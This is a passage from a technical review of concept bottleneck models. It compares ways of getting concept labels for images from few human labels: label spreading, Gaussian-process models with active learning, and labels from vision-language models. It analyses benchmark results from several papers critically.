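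The three datasets were 671 ultrasound scans of the placenta with 45 concepts, 254 breast ultrasounds with 7 concepts, and 3,205 skin images from SkinCon with its 22 most common concepts. Training used 70% of each dataset, so labelling 10% of the training images meant labelling about 47, 18 and 224 images. The results are averages over five runs.

| Images labelled | Placenta: accuracy / AUC | Breast: accuracy / AUC | Skin: accuracy / AUC |
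|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70.2% / 0.53 | 64.3% / 0.54 | 86.1% / 0.51 |
| 10% | 81.6% / 0.64 | 72.5% / 0.57 | 88.3% / 0.55 |
| 20% | 83.1% / 0.67 | 72.0% / 0.55 | 89.1% / 0.57 |
| 40% | 84.2% / 0.68 | 76.3% / 0.62 | 89.9% / 0.60 |
| 60% | 85.6% / 0.71 | 77.8% / 0.63 | 90.1% / 0.61 |
| 80% | 85.6% / 0.72 | 76.1% / 0.58 | 90.1% / 0.61 |
| 100% | 84.9% / 0.71 | 78.9% / 0.64 | 90.4% / 0.62 |

The accuracies are high, particularly for skin, but the AUCs are low. With 10% of the skin images labelled, an ordinary bottleneck model scored 88.2% with an AUC of 0.50, so it could not tell images with a concept from images without it. HyperCBM scored 88.3% with an AUC of 0.55, only slightly better than chance. Even with every image labelled, the AUC was 0.62, so a shortage of labels is not the main obstacle on this dataset. The concepts may be hard to see at this resolution, or the labels may be inconsistent.

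HyperCBM improves on SSCBM. With 10% of the data labelled, HyperCBM's AUC was 0.64 for the placenta, compared with 0.56 for SSCBM. The AUCs were 0.57 and 0.53 for the breast, and 0.55 and 0.53 for skin. Only the placenta result is convincing, because the other two gaps are within the spread between runs. With 40% labelled, HyperCBM led by about 0.04 to 0.08 on all three.

Better propagation accounts for less of this gain than the name suggests. On the placenta scans, a version with neither addition had an AUC of 0.56. Linking the concepts alone raised it to 0.63, and the new way of producing neighbour labels raised it to 0.64, with or without the linking. The experiment added the second hypergraph and the medical encoder together, so it cannot show which helped. The encoder is the simpler explanation, and anyone propagating labels can try a better encoder without building a hypergraph.

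Linking the concepts also has a drawback for an audit. If a cross and a flashing light usually occur together, a model that shares evidence between them will tend to predict both when only one is visible. This hides the rare combinations an auditor needs to find.

### Spreading labels over a graph of images

With 300 seeds and a million images, most images have no seed close by, but nearly all have close unlabelled neighbours. Label spreading links each image to its most similar images in a graph and passes labels along the links. A side view of an ambulance can then receive a label from a front view through unlabelled photographs taken at angles in between.

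Let $W_{ij}$ be the similarity of linked images $i$ and $j$, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of each image's total similarity to the others. The normalised matrix is $S = D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}$. If $Y$ holds the seed labels, with zeros for unlabelled images, each round computes

$$F^{(t+1)} = \alpha S F^{(t)} + (1-\alpha) Y.$$

The first term passes on the labels that neighbours have received, and the second adds the seed labels again in each round. The parameter $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, controls how far labels spread. A label passed along ten links keeps 35% of its strength at $\alpha = 0.9$ and 90% at $\alpha = 0.99$. The rounds converge to $(1-\alpha)(I-\alpha S)^{-1}Y$.

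*Probabilistic Label Spreading* (Klees, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a weighted average much like SSCBM's. The weight of seed $j$ for image $q$ is the entry $(q,j)$ of $(I-\alpha S)^{-1}$, so it depends on all the paths between them instead of the direct distance. The total weight measures how much evidence has reached an image, and Klees and colleagues use it to calculate confidence intervals. An image that no seed reaches gets a label divided evenly among the classes.

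Their tests used classes, not concepts. The task was to estimate how a crowd would divide its votes among the classes for each image, given a total of one vote for every ten images. On six image datasets, spreading had 1% to 6% lower error than nearest neighbours when both methods were tuned. The error was about 16% lower on an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, where points at opposite ends of a crescent belong together but lie far apart. With votes for only 1% of the images, spreading often did worse than simpler methods because some images had no useful path to a vote. A seed set of 300 among a million images is much sparser, at 0.03%.

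Computation is not much of an obstacle. Inverting the matrix directly would take time proportional to the cube of the number of images, but each image needs only about 20 links, so nearly all the entries are zero, which allows faster methods. Van Betteray, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Multigrid Acceleration for Efficient Label Spreading*, merge strongly linked images to form a series of smaller graphs, solve the smallest exactly and work back up to the full graph. A label can then cross the whole graph in one cycle instead of moving one link per round. They tested this on up to a million images, using a set of handwritten digits enlarged with altered copies.

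Klees and colleagues report that spreading one label through a million images takes 0.26 seconds, after up to ten hours of preparation on a graphics processor. At that rate, 300 seeds take 78 seconds. The weights do not depend on the labels, so they can be calculated once and reused for every concept.

Neighbours that share a scene but not a concept are still a problem in a graph, and can be a worse one, because a wrong label can spread through a whole cluster of ambulances. Klees and colleagues warn that the method suits only data in which nearby images have similar labels, and that image encoders meet this condition imperfectly. They recommend a lower $\alpha$ when more human labels are available.

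The graph's nodes can also represent objects instead of whole images. *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation for Uncertainty-aware Pseudo-Labeling of Object Detection Datasets* (2026) spreads labels between proposed objects, the parts of each image that a detector has picked out. A crop of a flashing light should resemble other flashing lights more than the side of an ambulance. This suits concepts that are objects, but not those that describe a whole scene. It also leaves out any light that the detector misses, because that light never enters the graph.

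## Gaussian processes and choosing which labels to buy next

A nearest-neighbour label of 0.71 can come from seeds that look almost identical to the photograph or from seeds that barely resemble it. A Gaussian process distinguishes these cases because it gives every prediction an error bar, which is wider for images far from the seeds. The error bars help a team decide which propagated labels to trust and which images to have people label next. *Concepts Worth Having*, by Debole and colleagues, introduces VH-CBM, a model that uses Gaussian processes for both purposes.

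### A prediction with an error bar

Suppose every image has a hidden score for "flashing light", which is positive if the light is present and negative if it is absent. A Gaussian process estimates the scores of all images from the labels of a few. It uses a kernel $k(x, x')$, which measures how similar two images are, and assumes that similar images have similar scores. More precisely, the scores of any set of images follow a joint normal distribution in which $k(x, x')$ is the covariance. Before anyone labels any images, each score has a mean of 0 and a variance of $k(x,x)$.

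VH-CBM calculates similarity from the embeddings $z$ and $z'$ of two images:

$$k(x,x') = \alpha^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z'\rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\right).$$

The length scale $\rho$ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. If $\alpha = 1$, two images have a similarity of 0.61 at a distance of $\rho$, 0.14 at $2\rho$ and 0.01 at $3\rho$.

The labels of the seeds then change the estimate for every other image. Let $K$ hold the similarities between seeds, $k_*$ the similarities between the new image $x_*$ and each seed, $y$ the seed labels (1 for present, −1 for absent) and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the labelling noise. The University of Edinburgh's *Gaussian processes*, a set of lecture notes, derives the new mean $m$ and variance $s^2$:

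$$m = k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad s^2 = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_*.$$

The mean is a weighted sum of the seed labels. The variance shrinks further from its prior value the closer the image is to the seeds.

With one positive seed, a starting variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the matrix $K + \sigma^2 I$ is the number 1.1.

| Similarity to the seed | Mean | Variance |
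|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 / 1.1 = 0.82 | 1 − 0.81 / 1.1 = 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 / 1.1 = 0.18 | 1 − 0.04 / 1.1 = 0.96 |

The first image probably shows a flashing light. The seed provides almost no information about the second, whose variance is still 96% of its starting value.

If we add a negative seed whose similarity to the positive one is 0.8, a new image with a similarity of 0.9 to both has a mean of 0, so its prediction is undecided, and a variance of 0.15. The prediction for an image unlike either seed is also undecided, with a mean of 0, but its variance is close to 1 because it has no labelled examples nearby.

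The formula for $s^2$ doesn't contain the labels $y$, so a team can calculate how much a label would reduce the uncertainty before paying for it. The notes call this property somewhat unrealistic, since a surprising label should make people less confident in the model. Because the formula omits the labels, an image also has the same variance for every concept if all concepts share the same seeds, kernel and noise. The variance can then help a team choose which images to label, but not which concepts to label them for. VH-CBM avoids this by fitting a separate kernel for each concept.

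### Too few examples or a fuzzy concept

Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*, distinguish predictions that are undecided because the concept is fuzzy from those that are undecided because there are too few examples. About 60% of people call an olive a fruit, and more examples would not settle the disagreement. Someone who has seen only one example of a "blicket", an unfamiliar object, is unsure what else counts as one, but more examples would help. Their method estimates a distribution over the probability that a concept is present. A wide distribution indicates too few examples, and a narrow one centred on 50% indicates a fuzzy concept.

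In one demonstration, with a single rabbit photograph as a positive example, another rabbit photograph received a probability of 0.96. Adding a dog as a negative example lowered that probability to 0.60, because the network's embeddings of dogs and rabbits are close together.

On drawn 3D shapes, Wang and colleagues' Gaussian process method ranked images about as well as a linear probe, sometimes from as few as ten examples. It was much better at recognising when a concept was fuzzy. The researchers made a concept fuzzy by randomly changing half of its positive labels to negative. An ensemble of 100 linear probes gave confident answers once it had eight examples, whereas the Gaussian process, with enough examples, correctly gave probabilities centred on 0.5. The case for replacing a linear probe with a Gaussian process therefore depends mainly on whether a team will use the error bars.

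### How VH-CBM works

VH-CBM (short for "Vision-plus-Human-guided" concept bottleneck model) has four steps:

1. A frozen network embeds every image. Debole and colleagues tried CLIP and DINO, a network that learns from images without text.
2. People label the concepts in the seed images.
3. One Gaussian process per concept learns from the seed labels and predicts the concept in every other image. A concept with several values, such as colour, gets a score for each value, so evidence for "red" lowers the probability of "blue".
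4. A linear layer learns to predict the class from the concept scores, using the class labels of all the training images.

The third step turns the score into a probability, taking the error bar into account. For a yes-or-no concept, a score of exactly 2 corresponds to a probability of 88%. If the score has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, the average probability is only about 78%.

Unlike label spreading, VH-CBM does not pass labels from one unlabelled image to the next. Labels therefore cannot reach distant images through a chain of intermediate ones, but errors cannot spread that way either.

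Each round of training on a powerful graphics processor took from 2 minutes for skin lesions to about 45 minutes for birds and faces. This is slow for a few hundred seeds, but much cheaper than the human work.

### What 340 labelled images achieved

Debole and colleagues tested VH-CBM on Shapes3d (drawn objects), CelebA (faces), Derma (skin lesions) and CUB (birds). They started with 40 randomly chosen, fully labelled images and labelled 60 more in each of five rounds, for a total of 340.

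That is 0.71% of the training images in Shapes3d but 7% of those in CUB. The counts are more useful than the percentages because a Gaussian process learns from the labelled seeds, however many images remain unlabelled. The paper's abstract mentions good results from labelling "as little as 1% of the data", but in a dataset of a million images, 1% would be 10,000 seeds, and 340 seeds would be 0.034%.

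The paper gives the total as 340 "samples" in one place and 340 "concepts" in another. Its appendix shows that each round collects as many individual judgements as it would take to label 60 images completely. For CelebA, which has 39 concepts, that is 2,340 judgements per round and 13,260 in total. For CUB, which has 112 concepts, the total is 38,080. Ramaswamy and colleagues' crowd workers took 46 seconds to check a list of 32 concepts. At that pace, the CUB judgements would take about 15 hours.

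The table gives macro F1 and AUC for the concepts, averaged over three runs. A model that always predicted "absent" would have a macro F1 of roughly 0.44 to 0.47 and an AUC of 0.5.

| Dataset | VH-CBM with CLIP | VH-CBM with DINO | Bottleneck model, 340 images | Bottleneck model, all images | Best baseline with labels from a vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.91 / 0.95 | 0.89 / 0.96 | 0.77 / 0.92 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.57 / 0.72 |
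| CelebA | 0.69 / 0.82 | 0.65 / 0.83 | 0.60 / 0.81 | 0.77 / 0.93 | 0.58 / 0.68 |
| Derma | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.66 / 0.92 | 0.56 / 0.80 | 0.65 / 0.91 | 0.42 / 0.57 |
| CUB | 0.82 / 0.92 | 0.89 / 0.94 | 0.70 / 0.84 | 0.86 / 0.97 | 0.79 / 0.91 |

On CUB, VH-CBM with DINO had a higher F1 but a lower AUC than a bottleneck model trained on all 4,800 images. The bottleneck model used ResNet-18, a smaller and older network, so some of the F1 difference probably comes from DINO's better embeddings. A linear probe on CLIP embeddings is a fairer comparison. With all the labels, about 14 times as many as VH-CBM used, the probe had an F1 only about 3 percentage points higher than VH-CBM with CLIP.

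Even this result may be too favourable. Debole and colleagues use 112 concepts for CUB, as Koh and colleagues did, and probably the same majority-vote labels. A random sample of 340 photographs would include about 164 of the 200 species, so a method could do well by recognising the species and copying its labels.

CelebA is a better test because its labels describe individual photographs. VH-CBM's AUC there was 0.82 or 0.83, hardly above the 0.81 of the bottleneck model with 340 images. Its higher F1 probably reflects where the threshold falls more than how well it ranks the faces. Labelling all 25,000 images raised the bottleneck model's AUC to 0.93, so VH-CBM saves human work here but ranks the faces clearly less well than a model trained on all the labels.

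The Derma result says less about concepts, because its seven "concepts" are diagnoses, and the class is whether the lesion is malignant.

Debole and colleagues also compared VH-CBM with linear probes trained on 340 images. VH-CBM had a higher F1 in six of the eight combinations of dataset and embedding. The exceptions were CelebA and Derma with DINO, where the probe did at least as well. They suggest that a straight boundary was enough to separate the concepts there. However, VH-CBM could choose which labels to buy, and the probes could not. When both methods used random labels, VH-CBM had a higher F1 in only four of the eight combinations after the last round, although it led in more of them early on. With 340 seeds, a linear probe is therefore about as good a choice if only accuracy matters.

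VH-CBM also separates concepts less well than a fully supervised bottleneck model. Debole and colleagues measured disentanglement, which is 1 if each concept score carries information about only one true concept. On CelebA, it was 0.40 for VH-CBM with CLIP and 0.75 for the fully supervised model. A VH-CBM score for one facial feature therefore partly reflects other features that tend to occur with it, which matters for auditors who look for rare combinations.

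### Whether the probabilities can be trusted

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's predicted probabilities and how often the concept is present. If a model gives each image in a group an 80% probability of containing the concept, and 60% of them contain it, the gap for that group is 0.20.

| Dataset | VH-CBM with CLIP | Linear probe, 340 images | Bottleneck model, 340 images |
|---|---|---|---|
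| Shapes3d | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| CelebA | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Derma | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| CUB | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

VH-CBM's probabilities were much better calibrated than the linear probe's on CelebA and CUB. A team could use them to accept confident labels automatically and send the rest to human annotators. The probe's probabilities would be misleading for this purpose on those datasets.

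The bottleneck models are a weak comparison. On Shapes3d, the fully supervised one had an F1 of 0.99 but a calibration error of 0.38. A model that is nearly always right can have such a large error only if its confidence is far too low, and rescaling its probabilities on held-out seed images would correct much of the error. Rescaling might also help the linear probes, but the comparison does not include rescaled probes.

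### Does choosing the labels help?

Active learning uses a model to select which examples people label next. In each round on CelebA, VH-CBM draws 95 random images, which give 3,705 image–concept pairs, and selects the 2,340 pairs it is least certain about for people to label. Drawing random images first keeps the model from using all the labels on a cluster of near-identical images.

Debole and colleagues conclude that this makes labelling more efficient. The F1 scores after the final round do not support a general gain.

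| Dataset | CLIP, chosen by uncertainty | CLIP, random | DINO, chosen by uncertainty | DINO, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| CelebA | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Derma | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| CUB | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Choosing labels by uncertainty raised F1 by about 0.02 on average with CLIP and lowered it by 0.02 with DINO. This may be partly because the method is not very selective, since it requests labels for 63% of the pairs in each pool. On Derma, choosing between concepts makes little sense because a single diagnosis determines the labels for all seven.

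Active selection also takes people slightly longer. Ramaswamy and colleagues' workers needed roughly 8 seconds per image plus 1.2 seconds per concept, including the time to guess the class. At that pace, spreading 2,340 judgements over 95 images instead of 60 adds about 9% to the working time. A team still needs separate, randomly selected labels to estimate base rates and errors.

### Better ways to choose

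Uncertainty alone is a poor guide if it mixes fuzzy concepts with concepts that need more examples. Expected information gain measures how much a label would teach the model. Let $p$ be the probability that a concept is present according to one plausible version of the model, and let $H$ be the entropy, which is 1 bit at 50% and 0 at 0% or 100%. The gain is

$$H(\text{average } p) - \text{average } H(p),$$

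with both averages taken over all the plausible versions. If every version gives 50%, the gain is zero, because the versions already agree that the concept is a toss-up. If half give 95% and half give 5%, the gain is 0.71 bits, because a label would show which half is right.

*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk et al., 2025) tested this on pairs of chatbot answers with ten concepts, such as helpfulness and honesty. A language model supplied the labels, each for one concept and one pair of answers. Over five runs, choosing labels by expected information gain improved concept accuracy faster than choosing at random, while choosing the concepts with the highest variance made no clear difference. This agrees with VH-CBM's results, although the data were text and the labels did not come from people.

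Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into a Graph of Concept Predictors*, prefer to label texts whose concepts are uncertain, that would change the model in different ways, and that are unlike the texts already labelled. Removing any one of these three criteria lowered class accuracy on all eight of their text benchmarks, but class accuracy is only indirect evidence about the concept labels.

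For rare concepts, finding positive examples may matter more than choosing uncertain images. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* uses an internal feature of a network to find likely examples. Its pipeline labels 1,000 images for each concept, including up to 500 in which the feature is active.

All these methods can fail when the model is confident for the wrong reason. A driving model can confuse pedestrians with red lights and still correctly predict "stop", because both require stopping. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) tested models that had learned to add handwritten digits from their sums alone. The models got at least 90% of the sums right but only about 43% of the digits, and their calibration error for the digits was about 0.70. Asking people to label the digits these models were least sure of would miss many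 of the mistakes.

The paper's remedy is to train several networks that give the same answers but whose concept predictions differ as much as possible. This lowered the calibration error to between 0.36 and 0.38. According to the tutorial *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), choosing labels by the networks' combined uncertainty corrects these confusions with fewer concept labels than ordinary active learning.

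A Gaussian process can make the same kind of mistake. If a bathroom image without a visible toilet is very close to seed images that show one, the model may predict the wrong label with a narrow error bar, so active selection never selects it for labelling. Buying labels for some randomly chosen images in every round is a simple safeguard.

### Scattered labels or complete ones

With a fixed number of judgements, a team can label every concept in a few images or a few concepts in each of many images. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (November 2026) compares the two. Its model assumes that each image belongs to one of $K$ hidden profiles, which are typical combinations of concepts:

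$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x) \prod_j p_{kj}(x)^{c_j}\,(1-p_{kj}(x))^{1-c_j}.$$

Here $\pi_k(x)$ is the probability that image $x$ has profile $k$, and $p_{kj}(x)$ is the probability of concept $j$ under that profile. Training omits the factors for missing labels.

A label for one concept also changes the predictions for others. Suppose two profiles are equally likely, and a red cross and a flashing light each have a probability of 75% under the first and 25% under the second. Seeing a cross raises the probability of the first profile from 50% to 75%, and that of the light from 50% to 62.5%. This helps fill in missing labels but, as in HyperCBM, can hide rare combinations.

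The experiment used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 143 and 892 concepts respectively. It kept either a random 10% of all labels or every label for a random 10% of images. The table gives the AUC for predicting a test image's remaining concepts after the model receives the correct labels for 20 concepts. The ordinary bottleneck model treats concepts as independent, so those 20 labels do not improve its predictions for the rest.

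| Dataset and model | All labels | 10% of labels, scattered | All labels for 10% of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, latent classes | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.939 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary bottleneck | 0.945 | 0.935 | 0.932 |
| CIFAR-100, latent classes | 0.960 | 0.947 | 0.933 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary bottleneck | 0.944 | 0.937 | 0.932 |

Scattered labels gave a slightly higher AUC than concentrated ones in every case, by 0.003 to 0.014, but they would take human workers longer. At 8 seconds per image and 1.2 seconds per concept, 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels would take about 315 hours if scattered over 45,000 images and 225 hours if concentrated on 4,500. The extra time may be worthwhile, since tripling the number of scattered labels raised the AUC by a similar amount, 0.004 to 0.012.

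These labels came from CLIP, and the models used CLIP embeddings, so predicting the labels was unusually easy. Even the smaller set of 4,500 images was far larger than a typical seed set. The paper also removed some of the human labels from CUB. The species accuracy of latent-class models was 72.4% with all the labels, 70.8% with half missing and 65.6% with 70% missing. But this experiment did not test complete labels on fewer images or measure concept accuracy.

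Complete labels are clearly better for studying combinations of concepts. If people judge a random 10% of the concepts in each image, "red cross" and "flashing light" are labelled together in only 1% of images. Judging every concept in 10% of images raises that to 10%.

Scattered labels also require a way to record concepts that nobody has judged. If a concept appears in 20% of images and people check for it in a random 10% of them, counting blanks as "absent" lowers its apparent base rate to 2%. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes this problem in a pipeline where an object detector looked only for concepts associated with an image's class, and training treated all other concepts as absent. When people checked a sample of concepts that the detector had not looked for but the model had scored highly, 72.9% were present. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic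 Explanations* avoids the problem by recording each concept as present, absent or not annotated, and training only on the first two.

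## Labels from vision-language models

A vision-language model can label images for a concept from its name alone, so nobody has to look at them. In 2021, Balayn and colleagues judged this kind of automation too inaccurate for SECA. At the time, most object detectors recognised only a fixed list of categories, so one trained on cars and dogs could not detect a flashing light. CLIP appeared the same year, followed by detectors and chat models that accept almost any phrase. Labelling a million images this way is now practical, but the accuracy of the labels varies widely between concepts and datasets.

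### Matching images to phrases

Label-free CBM (2023) is a bottleneck model that gets its concept scores from CLIP. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025), in *Show and Tell*, build on its procedure, which has five steps:

1. For each class, the language model GPT-3 lists the most important features for recognising it, the things most often seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to.
2. A filter removes phrases that are too long, too similar to a class name or to another phrase, or that match none of the training images well.
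3. CLIP embeds every training image and every phrase. The concept score is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings.
4. A linear layer learns to reproduce these scores from the internal features of an existing classifier.
5. A second linear layer, with most of its weights at zero, learns to predict the class from the concept scores.

Step 4 compares the layer's outputs for a concept with CLIP's scores for the same images. It subtracts the mean from each set, cubes the results and maximises the cosine similarity between the two. Cubing makes a score three times as far from the mean count 27 times as much, so training concentrates on the images that match a phrase unusually well or badly.

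This procedure produced 4,741 concepts for ImageNet. Scoring each of the 1.28 million training images on every concept gives about 6 billion scores, which would take people about 2 million hours at 1.2 seconds per judgement.

LaBo (2023), short for "Language in a Bottle", also takes its phrases from GPT-3, but it passes CLIP's similarities directly to the layer that predicts the class, with no equivalent of step 4. Its explanations therefore apply only to a classifier built on CLIP. Label-free CBM keeps the internal features of the existing classifier, but its new final layers may use them differently than the original final layers did.

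Neither method guarantees that a phrase describes something visible. Debole and colleagues found "loud, rasping voice" and "a Mohs hardness of 10" among Label-free CBM's concepts for birds, and "song is a trill" among LaBo's. CLIP still gives every photograph a score for these phrases. In *V2C-CBM*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2025) avoid the language model by starting with common English words and keeping those that match unlabelled photographs well. Their model identified bird species with 83.0% accuracy, compared with 81.9% for LaBo. For someone who already has seed images, the simplest solution is to use the concepts that people agreed on while labelling them.

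### Why a similarity score needs a threshold

A similarity of 0.24 does not mean a 24% chance that the concept is present. Suppose CLIP gives four photographs these scores:

| Photograph | "a flashing light" | "a blue sky" |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance at night, light on | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Ambulance in a garage, light off | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Van on a sunny road | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Van under grey clouds | 0.19 | 0.24 |

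The ambulance with its light on scores 0.24 for "a flashing light", and the van under grey clouds also scores 0.24 for "a blue sky". A shared threshold of 0.22 would wrongly assign "a blue sky" to the van photograph, and a shared threshold of 0.25 would miss the flashing light. The scores rank the photographs correctly for each concept, but each concept needs its own threshold.

Human labels can turn the similarity $s$ into a probability:

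$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(ws+b)}},$$

where $w$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each concept. With $w = 200$ for both concepts, $b = -45$ for the light and $b = -50$ for the sky, a similarity of 0.24 means a 95% chance of a flashing light but only a 12% chance of a blue sky.

Debole and colleagues set CLIP's thresholds this way, using human labels from part of the test set, so their CLIP results depend on some human labelling. A random seed set of 300 images can also provide thresholds for common concepts, but it contains too few examples of rare concepts for reliable thresholds.

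Standardising the scores does not solve the problem. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) standardise similarity scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. For phrases unrelated to the dataset, the standardised scores roughly follow a normal distribution, in which about 16% of values are above 1. A threshold of 1 would therefore mark an unrelated phrase as "present" in about one image in six.

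### Boxes from a detector

VLG-CBM (2024) labels images with Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts any phrase. Given an image and a concept, such as "flashing light", the detector returns boxes around possible matches, each with a confidence score. VLG-CBM discards the low-confidence boxes and labels the concept "present" if any remain. It then trains a concept layer on these labels. It can also use the cropped boxes as extra training images, so that the layer learns to recognise the concept without its usual background.

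Boxes make the labels easier to check, because a person can see at once whether a box contains a light. They could also help with SECA's labels, which require a concept to be both present and highlighted by the saliency map. Software could measure how much each box overlaps the highlighted area. Boxes suit objects and parts better than properties of a whole scene, such as darkness or fog.

### Yes-or-no questions

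A multimodal chat model can answer a question about each concept in each image. Debole and colleagues did this with LLaVA-Phi3, a small open model. Their prompt named the image's class, asked whether the image contained the concept, and requested only "yes" or "no". If the model gave some other answer twice, they recorded the concept as absent.

Naming the class in the prompt is risky because a model given a bird's species can answer a question about the bird's legs from general knowledge, even if the legs are hidden. This is another way of copying labels by class. In an audit, the prompt should leave out both the true class and the classifier's prediction.

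Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?*, let each model answer freely and then had the same model convert its answer to "present", "absent" or "none". The third option keeps unclear answers from becoming false negatives. They also gave the models the definitions the human annotators used, which makes the comparison between models and annotators fairer.

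Asking a vision-language model about 67 concepts in a million images takes 67 million questions, whereas CLIP needs to embed each image only once, however many concepts there are. Showing the model several images in a grid takes fewer questions but is less accurate. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, a multimodal model matched CUB's noisy human labels 74.00% of the time with single images and 69.46% with grids.

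### Free captions

The method in *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) does not need a list of concepts in advance. For most datasets, a small multimodal model writes five captions for each image, prompted for details such as colour, shape, texture and parts. The researchers vary the randomness of the wording so that the captions differ. Software replaces the names of classes and broader categories with neutral terms such as "the object". A text classifier then learns to predict the class from the captions alone.

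To find the concepts that matter, the method deletes a phrase $w$ from a caption $c$ and measures how much the score $z_y$ for the correct class falls:

$$\Delta(w) = \max\big(0,\; z_y(c) - z_y(c \text{ without } w)\big).$$

It then groups similar phrases and adds up their effects.

The text classifier identified 76.92% of bird species and 73.90% of ImageNet classes correctly, but these figures do not measure whether the captions are true. Cagliyan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge whether phrases fitted their classes. It accepted 92% of the bird phrases, but a phrase can fit a species without fitting a particular photograph. Their intervention test does not measure whether captions are true either. They added the top phrase for the correct species to each caption, whether or not it was true of the photograph, and accuracy on the 20 most misclassified species rose from 41.7% to 55.5%.

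Cagliyan and colleagues describe the design as free of leakage because the text classifier never receives the image. But the captions can still reveal the class through details that are not visible. A vision-language model that recognises a cardinal may write "red crest" even if the crest is out of view, and removing the word "cardinal" does not prevent this.

Captions are most useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to list. They are less suitable for filling in a table of labels, because a caption that doesn't mention a flashing light is weak evidence that the image contains none. Cagliyan and colleagues acknowledge that the system also cannot explain an existing classifier.

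### How well the labels match human ones

The most detailed comparison is *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, which Debole and colleagues published as a preprint in 2025 and in a journal in 2026. They used Shapes3d, CelebA and CUB, whose concept labels come from people or from how the images were made. The tasks were to detect a red pill shape in Shapes3d, predict the person's gender in CelebA and identify the species in CUB.

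Every method used the same list of concepts, so differences in the labels did not come from vocabulary. The table shows macro precision and recall.

| Source of labels | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO boxes | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 answers | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

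If "macro" here means the average over "present" and "absent", always giving the same answer would result in a recall of 0.5 on CelebA and CUB. CLIP's 0.58 on CUB and Grounding DINO's 0.54 on CelebA are only slightly better. On Shapes3d, CLIP chose one value from each group, such as one of ten wall colours. Random choices would result in a recall of about 0.14, so CLIP's 0.30 is better than chance but still poor.

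Debole and colleagues suggest that the models do badly on Shapes3d because its artificial pictures are unlike the models' training data. That is plausible, since the concepts themselves are simple colours and shapes and so are unlikely to be the difficulty. An auditor with other unusual images, such as X-rays or thermal photographs, can expect similar trouble.

The excellent results on CUB should be interpreted more cautiously, because the concept labels are probably the usual majority votes for each species. LLaVA-Phi3 was given the species, so its answers could draw partly on general knowledge. Grounding DINO's score of 0.97 is also surprisingly high compared with its 0.56 on faces. Some pipelines search an image only for concepts listed for its class, and if this one did, most of its boxes would match the class-level labels automatically. Testing the detector against the original labels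 of individual photographs, without giving it the species, would show whether this explains the high score.

### Good class predictions from poor concepts

Debole and colleagues then trained bottleneck models on each kind of label. In the table, "Naïve" is the model trained on LLaVA-Phi3's answers. Each cell gives the F1 for the class, then the paper's score for the concepts, AUC(C), both averaged over five runs.

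| Model | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck, human labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| Naïve | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |
| LaBo | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

Label-free CBM came within 0.03 of the standard bottleneck's class F1 on Shapes3d and CUB and exceeded it on CelebA, but its concept scores were far lower on all three datasets. LaBo's class score on CUB was low because, unlike the other models, it did not use a network already trained on those birds.

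The paper defines AUC(C) as the area under the ROC curve, averaged over the concepts. The reported values do not fit that definition, because random scores would give about 0.5 and most of the machine-labelled models fall well below that. If 0.17 were an ordinary AUC, reversing the model's concept scores would raise it to 0.83.

The area under the precision-recall curve is a more likely explanation, because its chance level is the base rate. Each Shapes3d image has 5 of the 42 concepts, so the base rate is 12%. In CUB it is about 20%. Scores of 0.17 and 0.25 would then be slightly better than chance. *Concepts Worth Having*, by much the same team, reports an AUC of 0.93 for a fully supervised bottleneck model on CelebA, compared with 0.75 here. Until the discrepancy is explained, these values can be compared with each other but not with AUCs from other papers.

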